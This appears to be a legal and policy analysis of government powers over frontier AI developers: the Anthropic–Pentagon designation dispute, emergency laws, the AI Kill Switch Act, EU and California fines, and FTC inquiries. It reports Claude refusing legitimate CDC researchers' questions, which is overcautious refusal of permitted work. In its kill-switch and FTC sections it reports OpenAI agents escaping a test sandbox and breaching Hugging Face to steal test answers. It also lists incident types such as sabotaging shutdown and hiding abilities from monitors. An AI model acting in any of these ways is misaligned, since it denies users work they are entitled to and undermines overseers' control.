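The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court was unwilling to manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology "during an active military conflict" and considered the financial risk to one company relatively contained.

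In September the court upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic manipulates the product by training Claude not to perform certain tasks. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not disagree with Lin's reading of section 3252, because that law is worded differently.

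Its evidence included an incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin's ruling describes what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that a model's training can block legitimate government work, but it is weak evidence about the two disputed restrictions, because those were contract terms.

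The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, since it had tolerated Anthropic's public advocacy for years. Lin pointed out that it had also tolerated the usage restrictions for two years. The Pentagon had tolerated both, so neither alone explains the timing. Its new demand for "all lawful uses" explains why a dispute began. But Michael's memorandum lists Anthropic's conduct in the press as one reason the risk had grown, which is hard to reconcile with a finding that its speech played no part.

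Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, as the words around it do. She warned that the government could otherwise designate as a risk any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions officials dislike. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that even the ability to send software updates could now make a supplier a risk.

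The ruling could affect safety work at every frontier developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, training a model not to help design a nerve agent manipulates its function as much as training it not to help with surveillance. An agency must still find that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the court applied the second condition leniently, accepting that the Pentagon could prefer a "clean break" to reviewing each use of Claude.

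Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The FASCSA designation remains in force unless Anthropic wins. In California, the government had also appealed against the March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

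### What contractors may still do

Hegseth's post would have made a company choose between the military and Anthropic. An aircraft manufacturer with one Pentagon contract could not have used Claude even to answer airline customers' emails. Government lawyers conceded in court that no statute allowed this.

The formal bans are narrower. Under section 3252, the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic as a contractor or subcontractor on national security systems. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department told the California court that a contractor could still use Claude under a general licence to write software for such a system.

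The FASCSA ban, the one still in force, is stricter on this point. It applies to contractors through a standard clause, FAR 52.204-30, which forbids them from supplying or using a banned product "as part of the performance of the contract". If the aircraft manufacturer's Pentagon contract contains that clause and names Anthropic, its engineers cannot use Claude to write the aircraft's software, though they can still use it to write software for a passenger jet. The D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

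It is less clear whether the clause covers a payroll program that runs on Claude and pays the engineers on both projects. A contractor may also not know that a program it bought uses Claude. National Law Review expects some companies to remove Anthropic's products entirely to avoid these questions, so the ban could have some of the effect of Hegseth's post without the same legal problem.

### How much money was at stake

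The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.7% of the $14 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic reported in February 2026. A developer with so little of its revenue at risk can afford to refuse.

The larger threat was the loss of business from other customers. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly value of the agreement. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a project for the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency.

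These forecasts come from the company seeking an injunction, and Lin's March order blocked the broadest measures before anyone could test the forecasts. The narrower FASCSA ban stayed in force, but investors do not seem to have thought it crippling. The D.C. Circuit noted reports that Anthropic's valuation had since risen above $900 billion.

The pressure had not made Anthropic drop its two restrictions by the September ruling, but it may have had more effect on other companies. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process. A smaller developer that depended on defence work would find it much harder to refuse the Pentagon's terms than Anthropic did.

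### Purchasing and release to everyone else

An agency's purchasing terms can require a developer to fix a fault before the agency will buy a model, and the agency can set them while the model is still in training. But such terms control only the agency's own use. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 while the Pentagon's ban was in force, and the government had to use export law to take it offline.

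A condition in a government contract could still change the public version of a model if the developer did not want to maintain two versions. Large developers can often afford to maintain both. Anthropic already offers Claude Gov, a separate set of models for national security customers, so it could make a concession to the Pentagon without changing what the public gets.

Officials also don't have to use these powers for safety. An agency could require developers to protect their weights better or accept outside testing as a condition of sale. In this case, the Pentagon used its buying power to remove a developer's own limits, including one the developer had set because it thought its model was unreliable. The June memorandum makes the agencies buying the models responsible for ensuring that they are reliable and controllable, so this requirement gives such a limit less support than it might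 seem to.

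## Emergency powers and shutdown orders

No US statute expressly lets officials stop a training run or shut down a model because it is dangerous. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order took two models offline for everyone only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. To halt a model's training or cut off Americans' access to it, a president would have to adapt an emergency law that Congress wrote for factories, foreign threats or telephone networks.

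### What the Defense Production Act can compel

President Biden used the information-gathering part of the Defense Production Act to demand reports from AI developers. Title I of the Act is more forceful. It lets the president make companies accept government contracts and fill them before other customers' orders, and allocate materials, services and facilities. Agencies regularly use priority orders, including for software (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). The allocation power is largely untested in court. Officials used it in the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers.

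The president can control how a material reaches the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defence. He must also find that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026).

Under these powers, the president can make companies supply things, but he has no express power to forbid a company to train or release a model. He might get that result indirectly. For example, if a developer were training a model on 100,000 rented chips and the Pentagon ordered the cloud company to reserve them for defence work, the developer would have to pause or move the run. Advanced chips are scarce, so the president might be able to make the findings required for such an order. But the Pentagon would need real defence work for the chips, and the developer could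 argue in court that the order was a disguised ban that Congress had never authorised.

Title I is also temporary. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress later revived it. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts but can arguably still place orders under contracts that were already rated (Haynes Boone, *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*). The December 2025 defence bill extended the Act to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A stopgap funding act then moved the date to 11 December (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026), and President Trump signed it on 2 September (Mondaq, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). Title I was therefore still in force in early December 2026, but would expire within days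 unless Congress extended it again.

A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April 2026 for a bill that would renew the Act until 2031 and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The limit might not restrain presidents much, because they can declare national emergencies themselves.

### The threat to use it against Anthropic

In February, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), but officials did not say publicly exactly what they would order. Rozenshtein considered two possible orders, one requiring Anthropic to drop the contract's limits on use and another requiring it to retrain the model.

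If the Pentagon wanted only to remove the contractual limits on Claude, it could argue that it was buying the same model on different terms. The Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that it sells no version without those limits, so the Pentagon was demanding a new product. Under the Act's regulations, a company can normally refuse a priority order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, said neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government.

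An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some agencies believe they can require companies to supply things those companies do not ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it wanted agencies to have that power. The government could answer that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Anthropic could also claim that the order violated the First Amendment by forcing it to express values it rejects, but courts have not settled whether training a model is expression.

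The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, finding that the government wanted a power that Congress had chosen not to give it. The comparison only partly helps Anthropic, because the FBI relied on a general law about court orders, while the Defense Production Act is expressly about compelling companies.

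Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to obey any order under protest, because disobedience is a crime, and to ask a judge within days to block it temporarily. He also pointed out that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by calling Anthropic a security risk while claiming that the military could not do without its product. Lawfare reported that by that Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threatened order in favour of the supply-chain designation, so no court ruled on the order.

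Even if the Pentagon had won completely, it would have gained a less restricted Claude, and the public would not have lost access to any model. The power to compel supply can work against safety, because officials could use it to obtain a model that its developer had decided to withhold.

### Sanctions, foreign technology and communications

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the usual basis for American sanctions. After declaring an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, the president can block transactions involving property in which a foreigner has an interest. US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, according to the essay in Harvard Law Review, so an order cutting off certain foreign users of a model would not be entirely new.

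But the president cannot use the Act to restrict "informational materials", such as publications and films. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A chatbot's written answers arguably fall under the exception too, though no court has ruled on this.

For a training run inside the United States, the greater obstacle is the requirement that the threat be foreign. If a Californian company discovers that its model can design a virus, the danger is domestic. Officials could point to foreign investors or the risk of foreign theft, but a court might consider this a pretext. The Supreme Court recently read the Act narrowly when it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

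Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in 2019 under the same Act, lets the Commerce Department prohibit deals involving information technology from companies linked to a foreign adversary. The department used it in 2024 to ban sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. It could probably use the order against a Chinese chatbot in the United States, but the order is a poor basis for acting against an American developer because it was designed to keep foreign technology out.

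Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close radio stations in a national emergency, and close or take over facilities for wire communication if he proclaims a war or threat of war. Wire communication includes telephone lines and arguably the internet, so a president might claim the power to disconnect a data centre from its users. But a training run can continue without users, and a dangerous model is not in itself a threat of war. Even in wartime, closing a shared data centre could also cut off hospitals and banks.

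### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create a power designed for AI. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. Under it, the Department of Homeland Security would require covered companies to be able to stop a model from answering, suspend particular users and shut the whole system down.

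The bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular system, the bill would not cover a new model at first. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it had no revenue in 2025. The department could correct this in the yearly update of the definitions that the bill requires.

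A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means one of the following:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
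- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

If the department found that such an incident had occurred, it could order the company to take proportionate action, from suspending one account to a complete shutdown. It would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the weights and activity records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. It would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order would stay in force while the department considered the request. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

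The department could impose penalties of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. In both cases the company would get a hearing first.

The sponsors say the bill addresses both the Hugging Face breach and the Fable 5 dispute, in which the government "had to awkwardly use an export law" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The text does not fit the Fable 5 dispute well, because the department could issue an order only after an incident, and a jailbreak that researchers had demonstrated but nobody had used to cause harm would probably not count as one.

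### Why the bill might have missed the Hugging Face breach

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also points out that the bill covers systems a company offers to others, while the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released.

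The department could answer that the test ended when the agents left their sandbox. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which another company's servers are not. But it does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could say that the agents were still trying to complete the task it had set them. OpenAI would have a stronger defence in the fact that one of the models was unreleased. GPT-5.6 Sol, which some of the agents used, might also have failed the revenue test because it was new.

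Timing may explain the gap. The copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the drafters probably did not have such a breach in mind. They could close the gap by covering any test that affects computers outside the developer's control, whether or not the model is on sale.

The 15-day deadline would also have been slow. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. If it had first learned of its role that day, it could have waited until 5 August to report.

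The bill is in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. He says it does not slow model development and, as written, does not affect models with published weights (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

### Shutting down a model or stopping one user

Anthropic opposes requirements to build switches that would shut down an entire model if its developer lost control of it. In its October letter to California's governor, the company argued that disabling a misbehaving agent or cutting off a particular customer would be more effective, CNA reported. A hospital that uses a model to schedule operations should not lose it because a criminal misused an account elsewhere.

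Supporters reply that no law guarantees that developers can shut a system down if it escapes human control. The bill also allows the narrower measures Anthropic prefers, and directs the department to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems.

The better measure depends on where the fault lies. Suspending one customer works when that customer is the problem. But if training has given a model a hidden tendency to deceive, every copy has it, and operators may not know which agents to stop. Anthropic disabled two whole models within hours in June, so it can evidently already do what the bill would require. Its objection is a better argument for limiting when officials may order a shutdown than for letting developers go without the ability to carry one out.

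### A dangerous ability found during training

Suppose that on 1 March a California developer is halfway through training a model in Texas. Its tests show that the model can give a novice working instructions for making a dangerous virus. The developer tells federal officials that day but wants to finish training and plans to release the model in June.

| Who could act | Legal basis | Earliest action | Could it stop the training? |
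|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its own decision | 1 March | Yes |
| Commerce Department | Is-informed letter under export law | 1 March | Only if the work depends on foreign staff or sending the weights abroad |
| President | Defense Production Act, Title I | Within days | Perhaps, by taking over the chips; legally doubtful |
| President | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Within days | Unlikely, because the danger is domestic |
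| President | Communications Act, section 706 | After proclaiming a war or threat of war | No clear power |
| California | SB 53 | No power to stop it | No |
| European Commission | Interim measure under the AI Act | Probably close to the June launch | No |

The letter is the fastest formal option, and it could halt the project that evening if half of the research team are foreign nationals. If the letter could not stop the training, officials could call the chief executive and threaten to restrict exports of the finished model, which might persuade the company to pause. The Kill Switch Act would not help, because the developer has not offered the model to anyone and the discovery came from a test. The FRONTIER Act, another pending bill, fits better because it would let the commerce secretary suspend development as soon as the developer received an order.

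The answer could be different if the model produced designs for a nuclear weapon. The Atomic Energy Act restricts this information even when a private person creates it, and lets the attorney general ask a court for an injunction before anyone breaks the law. In 1979 the government used the act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. A judge issued a temporary order within a day or so and a longer one about two weeks later, but the government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. No equivalent law restricts information about viruses in general.

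Pausing training would do less collateral damage than shutting down a model already in use, because no hospital or business depends on the unfinished model. Developers regularly save copies of the weights during training, so they can resume from almost the same point. If the 100,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, leaving them idle for 10 days would cost $48 million, or less if the developer used them for other work. But the saved weights would already contain the dangerous ability. An order that only stopped training would leave the weights open to theft, and the developer's staff could keep using the model internally.

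## Fines, investigations and court orders after the fact

Officials in the US and EU can punish a developer that breaks its duties, but they have few clear powers to halt a training run. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can obtain orders that bind a company for 20 years.

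### The largest possible fines

| Law | Who acts | What they must prove | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | European Commission | The developer of a general-purpose AI model broke the Act intentionally or negligently | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 99, prohibited practices | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | The company sold or used an AI system in a way the Act bans | 7% of yearly worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher |
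| California, SB 53 | Attorney general, in court | A large frontier developer failed to publish or report something, made a false statement or broke its own framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Attorney general, in court | A large frontier developer failed to report or made a false statement | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

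The New York figures are the ones the governor's office announced in December 2025. Illinois cannot impose fines under SB 315 before January 2027, when the law's first duties begin.

The European Commission can fine a developer without showing that anyone was harmed. Under its *Article 101*, a misleading answer to a request for information is enough. The Commission sets the fine itself, and appealing is risky because the Court of Justice can increase the fine as well as cancel or reduce it. The maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole corporate group, according to the law firm Freshfields. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned more than $400 billion in 2025, so a breach by Google's AI division could lead to a fine of over $12 billion.

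Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, a copy of the Act's penalty rules, gives the higher limit of 7% for prohibited practices. Since 2 December 2026, these have included AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. A company could therefore face a larger fine for a tool that makes such images than for failing to reduce the risk that its model helps someone make a biological weapon.

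In California, only the attorney general can seek the penalty under SB 53, and its size depends on how serious the violation is, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must also report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause sets no fine for them if they fail to. SB 53 penalizes developers for breaching its duties rather than for causing harm, so a developer that followed a weak framework, reported on time and still caused a catastrophe would owe no penalty under it.

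Suppose a large developer has a turnover of $65 billion a year. The maximum fine under Article 101 is then $1.95 billion, or about 11 days' turnover. California's $1 million is about 0.0015% of annual turnover, or roughly eight minutes' worth.

California's legislators had considered much larger penalties. An analysis by the California Legislature lists an amendment that cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of a model's computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model whose computation cost $1 billion, those caps would have been $100 million and $300 million.

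### Why last year's turnover matters

The EU limit on fines depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, which can be far below what a fast-growing company earns now. Anthropic's run rate, which projects a recent month's or quarter's revenue over a full year, passed $65 billion in July 2026, according to the Weiss Ratings investment newsletter *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. But its 2025 revenue was $4.59 billion, according to its stock market listing filing, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Three percent of that is about $138 million.

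Anthropic earned $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and 3% of that alone is almost $1 billion. If the percentage applies to the year before the Commission's decision, as in EU competition law, a fine imposed in January 2027 could be more than seven times as large as one imposed in December 2026 for the same conduct. The Commission therefore has some reason to wait, although waiting also leaves the fault uncorrected for longer.

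### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in 1968. In its simplest form, a company that cares only about money will break a rule if

G > p × F

where G is its gain from breaking the rule, p is the probability that it will be fined and F is the size of the fine.

Suppose the company with $65 billion in revenue could skip its last month of safety tests and launch a model early, adding 5%, or about $270 million, to that month's revenue. The maximum EU fine of $1.95 billion would deter it if it thought the chance of being fined was more than about 14%. If it expected a quarter of the maximum, which is more realistic for a first offence, the chance would have to be more than about 56%. California's $1 million fine would not deter it even if the fine were certain. The EU fine would not deter it either if the maximum were only $138 million because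 the company had been much smaller the year before.

The formula also fails when the possible harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a $1.5 billion precaution would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so society is much better off if the company takes the precaution. But a company worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than $1 trillion, however large the penalty. Its expected loss is therefore at most $1 billion, so it saves money on average by skipping the $1.5 billion precaution.

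In 1984, the law and economics scholar Steven Shavell argued that rules enforced before an accident work better than liability afterwards when those responsible could not pay for the harm or might escape being sued. In 1986 he called the inability to pay the judgment-proof problem. The developer of a frontier model that caused a disaster might be unable to pay for the harm, and might escape being sued if investigators could not tell which model an attacker had used.

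Fining a company for skipping the precaution partly solves the problem, because officials don't have to wait for a disaster. If the company also faces a 50% chance of the $1.95 billion EU fine, its expected loss rises from $1 billion to nearly $2 billion, and the $1.5 billion precaution becomes cheaper. This works only if officials can find out that the company skipped the precaution. Fines also do little about faults that nobody notices before launch, such as the weakness in Fable 5.

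### Fines imposed so far

By early December 2026, no fine on a frontier developer was publicly known under either the AI Act's rules for models or SB 53. The Commission had been able to fine model developers for only four months. Luka, the developer of Replika, was fined under the GDPR, which is not a frontier AI law.

An early complaint in California shows how hard it may be to prove that a developer broke its own framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for hacking. The group said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, but admitted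 that the wording was ambiguous. Because developers write their own frameworks, they can word them in ways that allow this defence. Even if the state had clearly won, OpenAI would have faced a fine of at most $1 million per violation.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if a company says or omits something likely to mislead reasonable consumers about a matter that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The law has no compute threshold, and the FTC doesn't need a new statute to apply it to an AI company.

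An investigation usually starts with a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena for documents, written answers or testimony. A company can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow the demand, and if the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. Under section 6(b) of the same Act, the FTC can also order companies to report on their business even if it doesn't suspect any of them of an offence. In October 2026 it sent such orders about personalised pricing to nine companies and gave them 45 days to answer, according to The National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026).

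The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act unless the act also breaks a more specific rule. It can sue for an order to stop the conduct, but it often settles by a consent order, in which the company accepts conditions without admitting that it broke the law. These orders usually last 20 years. A company that breaks one can be fined up to $53,088 per violation, the same maximum that Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates (October 26* (2026) gives for breaches of an FTC rule against impersonation. If a court counted 100,000 misled users as separate violations, the maximum fine would be about $5.3 billion.

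### Orders to delete models

The FTC has also made companies destroy algorithms that they built with data they should not have had or used.

| Company | Year | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | It deceived Facebook users about the data it collected through a personality quiz | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
| Everalbum | 2021 | It misled users of its photo app about face recognition and kept photos from closed accounts | Face recognition models trained on users' photos |
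| WW (Weight Watchers) | 2022 | It collected children's data without their parents' consent | The data and algorithms built with it |
| Ring | 2023 | Its staff could watch customers' private videos, and it used videos for training without consent | Models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully viewed |
| Rite Aid | 2023 | Its face recognition system wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves | The images and algorithms based on them |

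A similar order against a frontier developer could cost far more than any fine in the first table, because the company would lose the model and have to pay for a new training run. It would also be harder to justify, because unlawfully obtained data might be a tiny part of what a frontier developer uses, whereas Everalbum trained its models largely on its users' photos. Engineers have no reliable way to remove the influence of a few documents from a trained model, so a court would have to choose between ordering the whole model destroyed and accepting a weaker remedy. The companies in the table mostly agreed to their orders, so judges have had little chance to rule on the limits of the FTC's authority.

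The legal ground for deletion in these cases is also unlawful data rather than danger, so officials could not use them as a precedent for destroying a lawfully trained model because it was good at hacking.

### The 2026 inquiry into AI developers

*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported on 30 September 2026 that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing organisation METR. The investigation followed the Hugging Face breach and other cases in which AI agents had got into outside systems. Two weeks after the report, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) lists the subjects of the demands as security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies.

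On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). By 4 November the FTC had announced no formal action against either developer, according to Infobae (*Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad*, 2026).

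The request for marketing materials suggests the FTC is considering a deception case. If a developer told customers it kept its agents under control while its records showed repeated escapes, the FTC could argue that it had misled them. The frameworks that SB 53 makes developers publish might also count as claims to the public. A developer that promised little would be harder to accuse of deception, which gives companies a reason to limit what they promise in their frameworks.

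An unfairness case over the Hugging Face breach would be harder, because the agents stole test answers from a company and caused consumers no obvious injury. But The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes that the FTC has acted against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to secure customers' data. The agency could try to extend that approach to failures to contain an agent.

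The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Reuters in September that logs showed the systems had followed instructions and not acted on their own, Infobae reported. That view makes it easier to hold developers responsible. But telling an agent to do well in a hacking test is different from telling it to attack Hugging Face, and a court would probably ask whether the company should have foreseen the attack. Ferguson also co-chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, so a developer that settles with the FTC may also be thinking about its relations with the White House.

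State officials can bring similar cases. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of ChatGPT.

### Penalties that affect later releases

A consent order can control products that do not exist when the company signs it. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking a 2012 FTC order on privacy. That was about 9% of its revenue for the previous year, three times the percentage the AI Act sets for fines on model developers. The new order also required Facebook to do a privacy review of every new or modified product before launching it. Rite Aid's order banned the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

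If the FTC proves or settles a case against a frontier developer, it could ask for something similar, such as an outside test of containment before each new model runs with access to the internet. That would put a condition on internal use as well as release, which few existing powers do. But the order would bind only that company, which could still skip the test if it was willing to risk the penalty. A later commission can also cancel an order. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, citing the Trump administration's AI policy.

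Companies sometimes change their plans before officials have proved anything. Anthropic warned in its stock market filing that the FTC inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, Curi reported. The AI Act also gives developers a reason to make commitments early, because the Commission must take account of those made under the Code of Practice when it sets a fine.

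The threat of EU penalties may already have affected one launch. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-capable Llama models in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Its main concern was whether the GDPR allowed it to train on Europeans' posts. It released the models elsewhere two months later.
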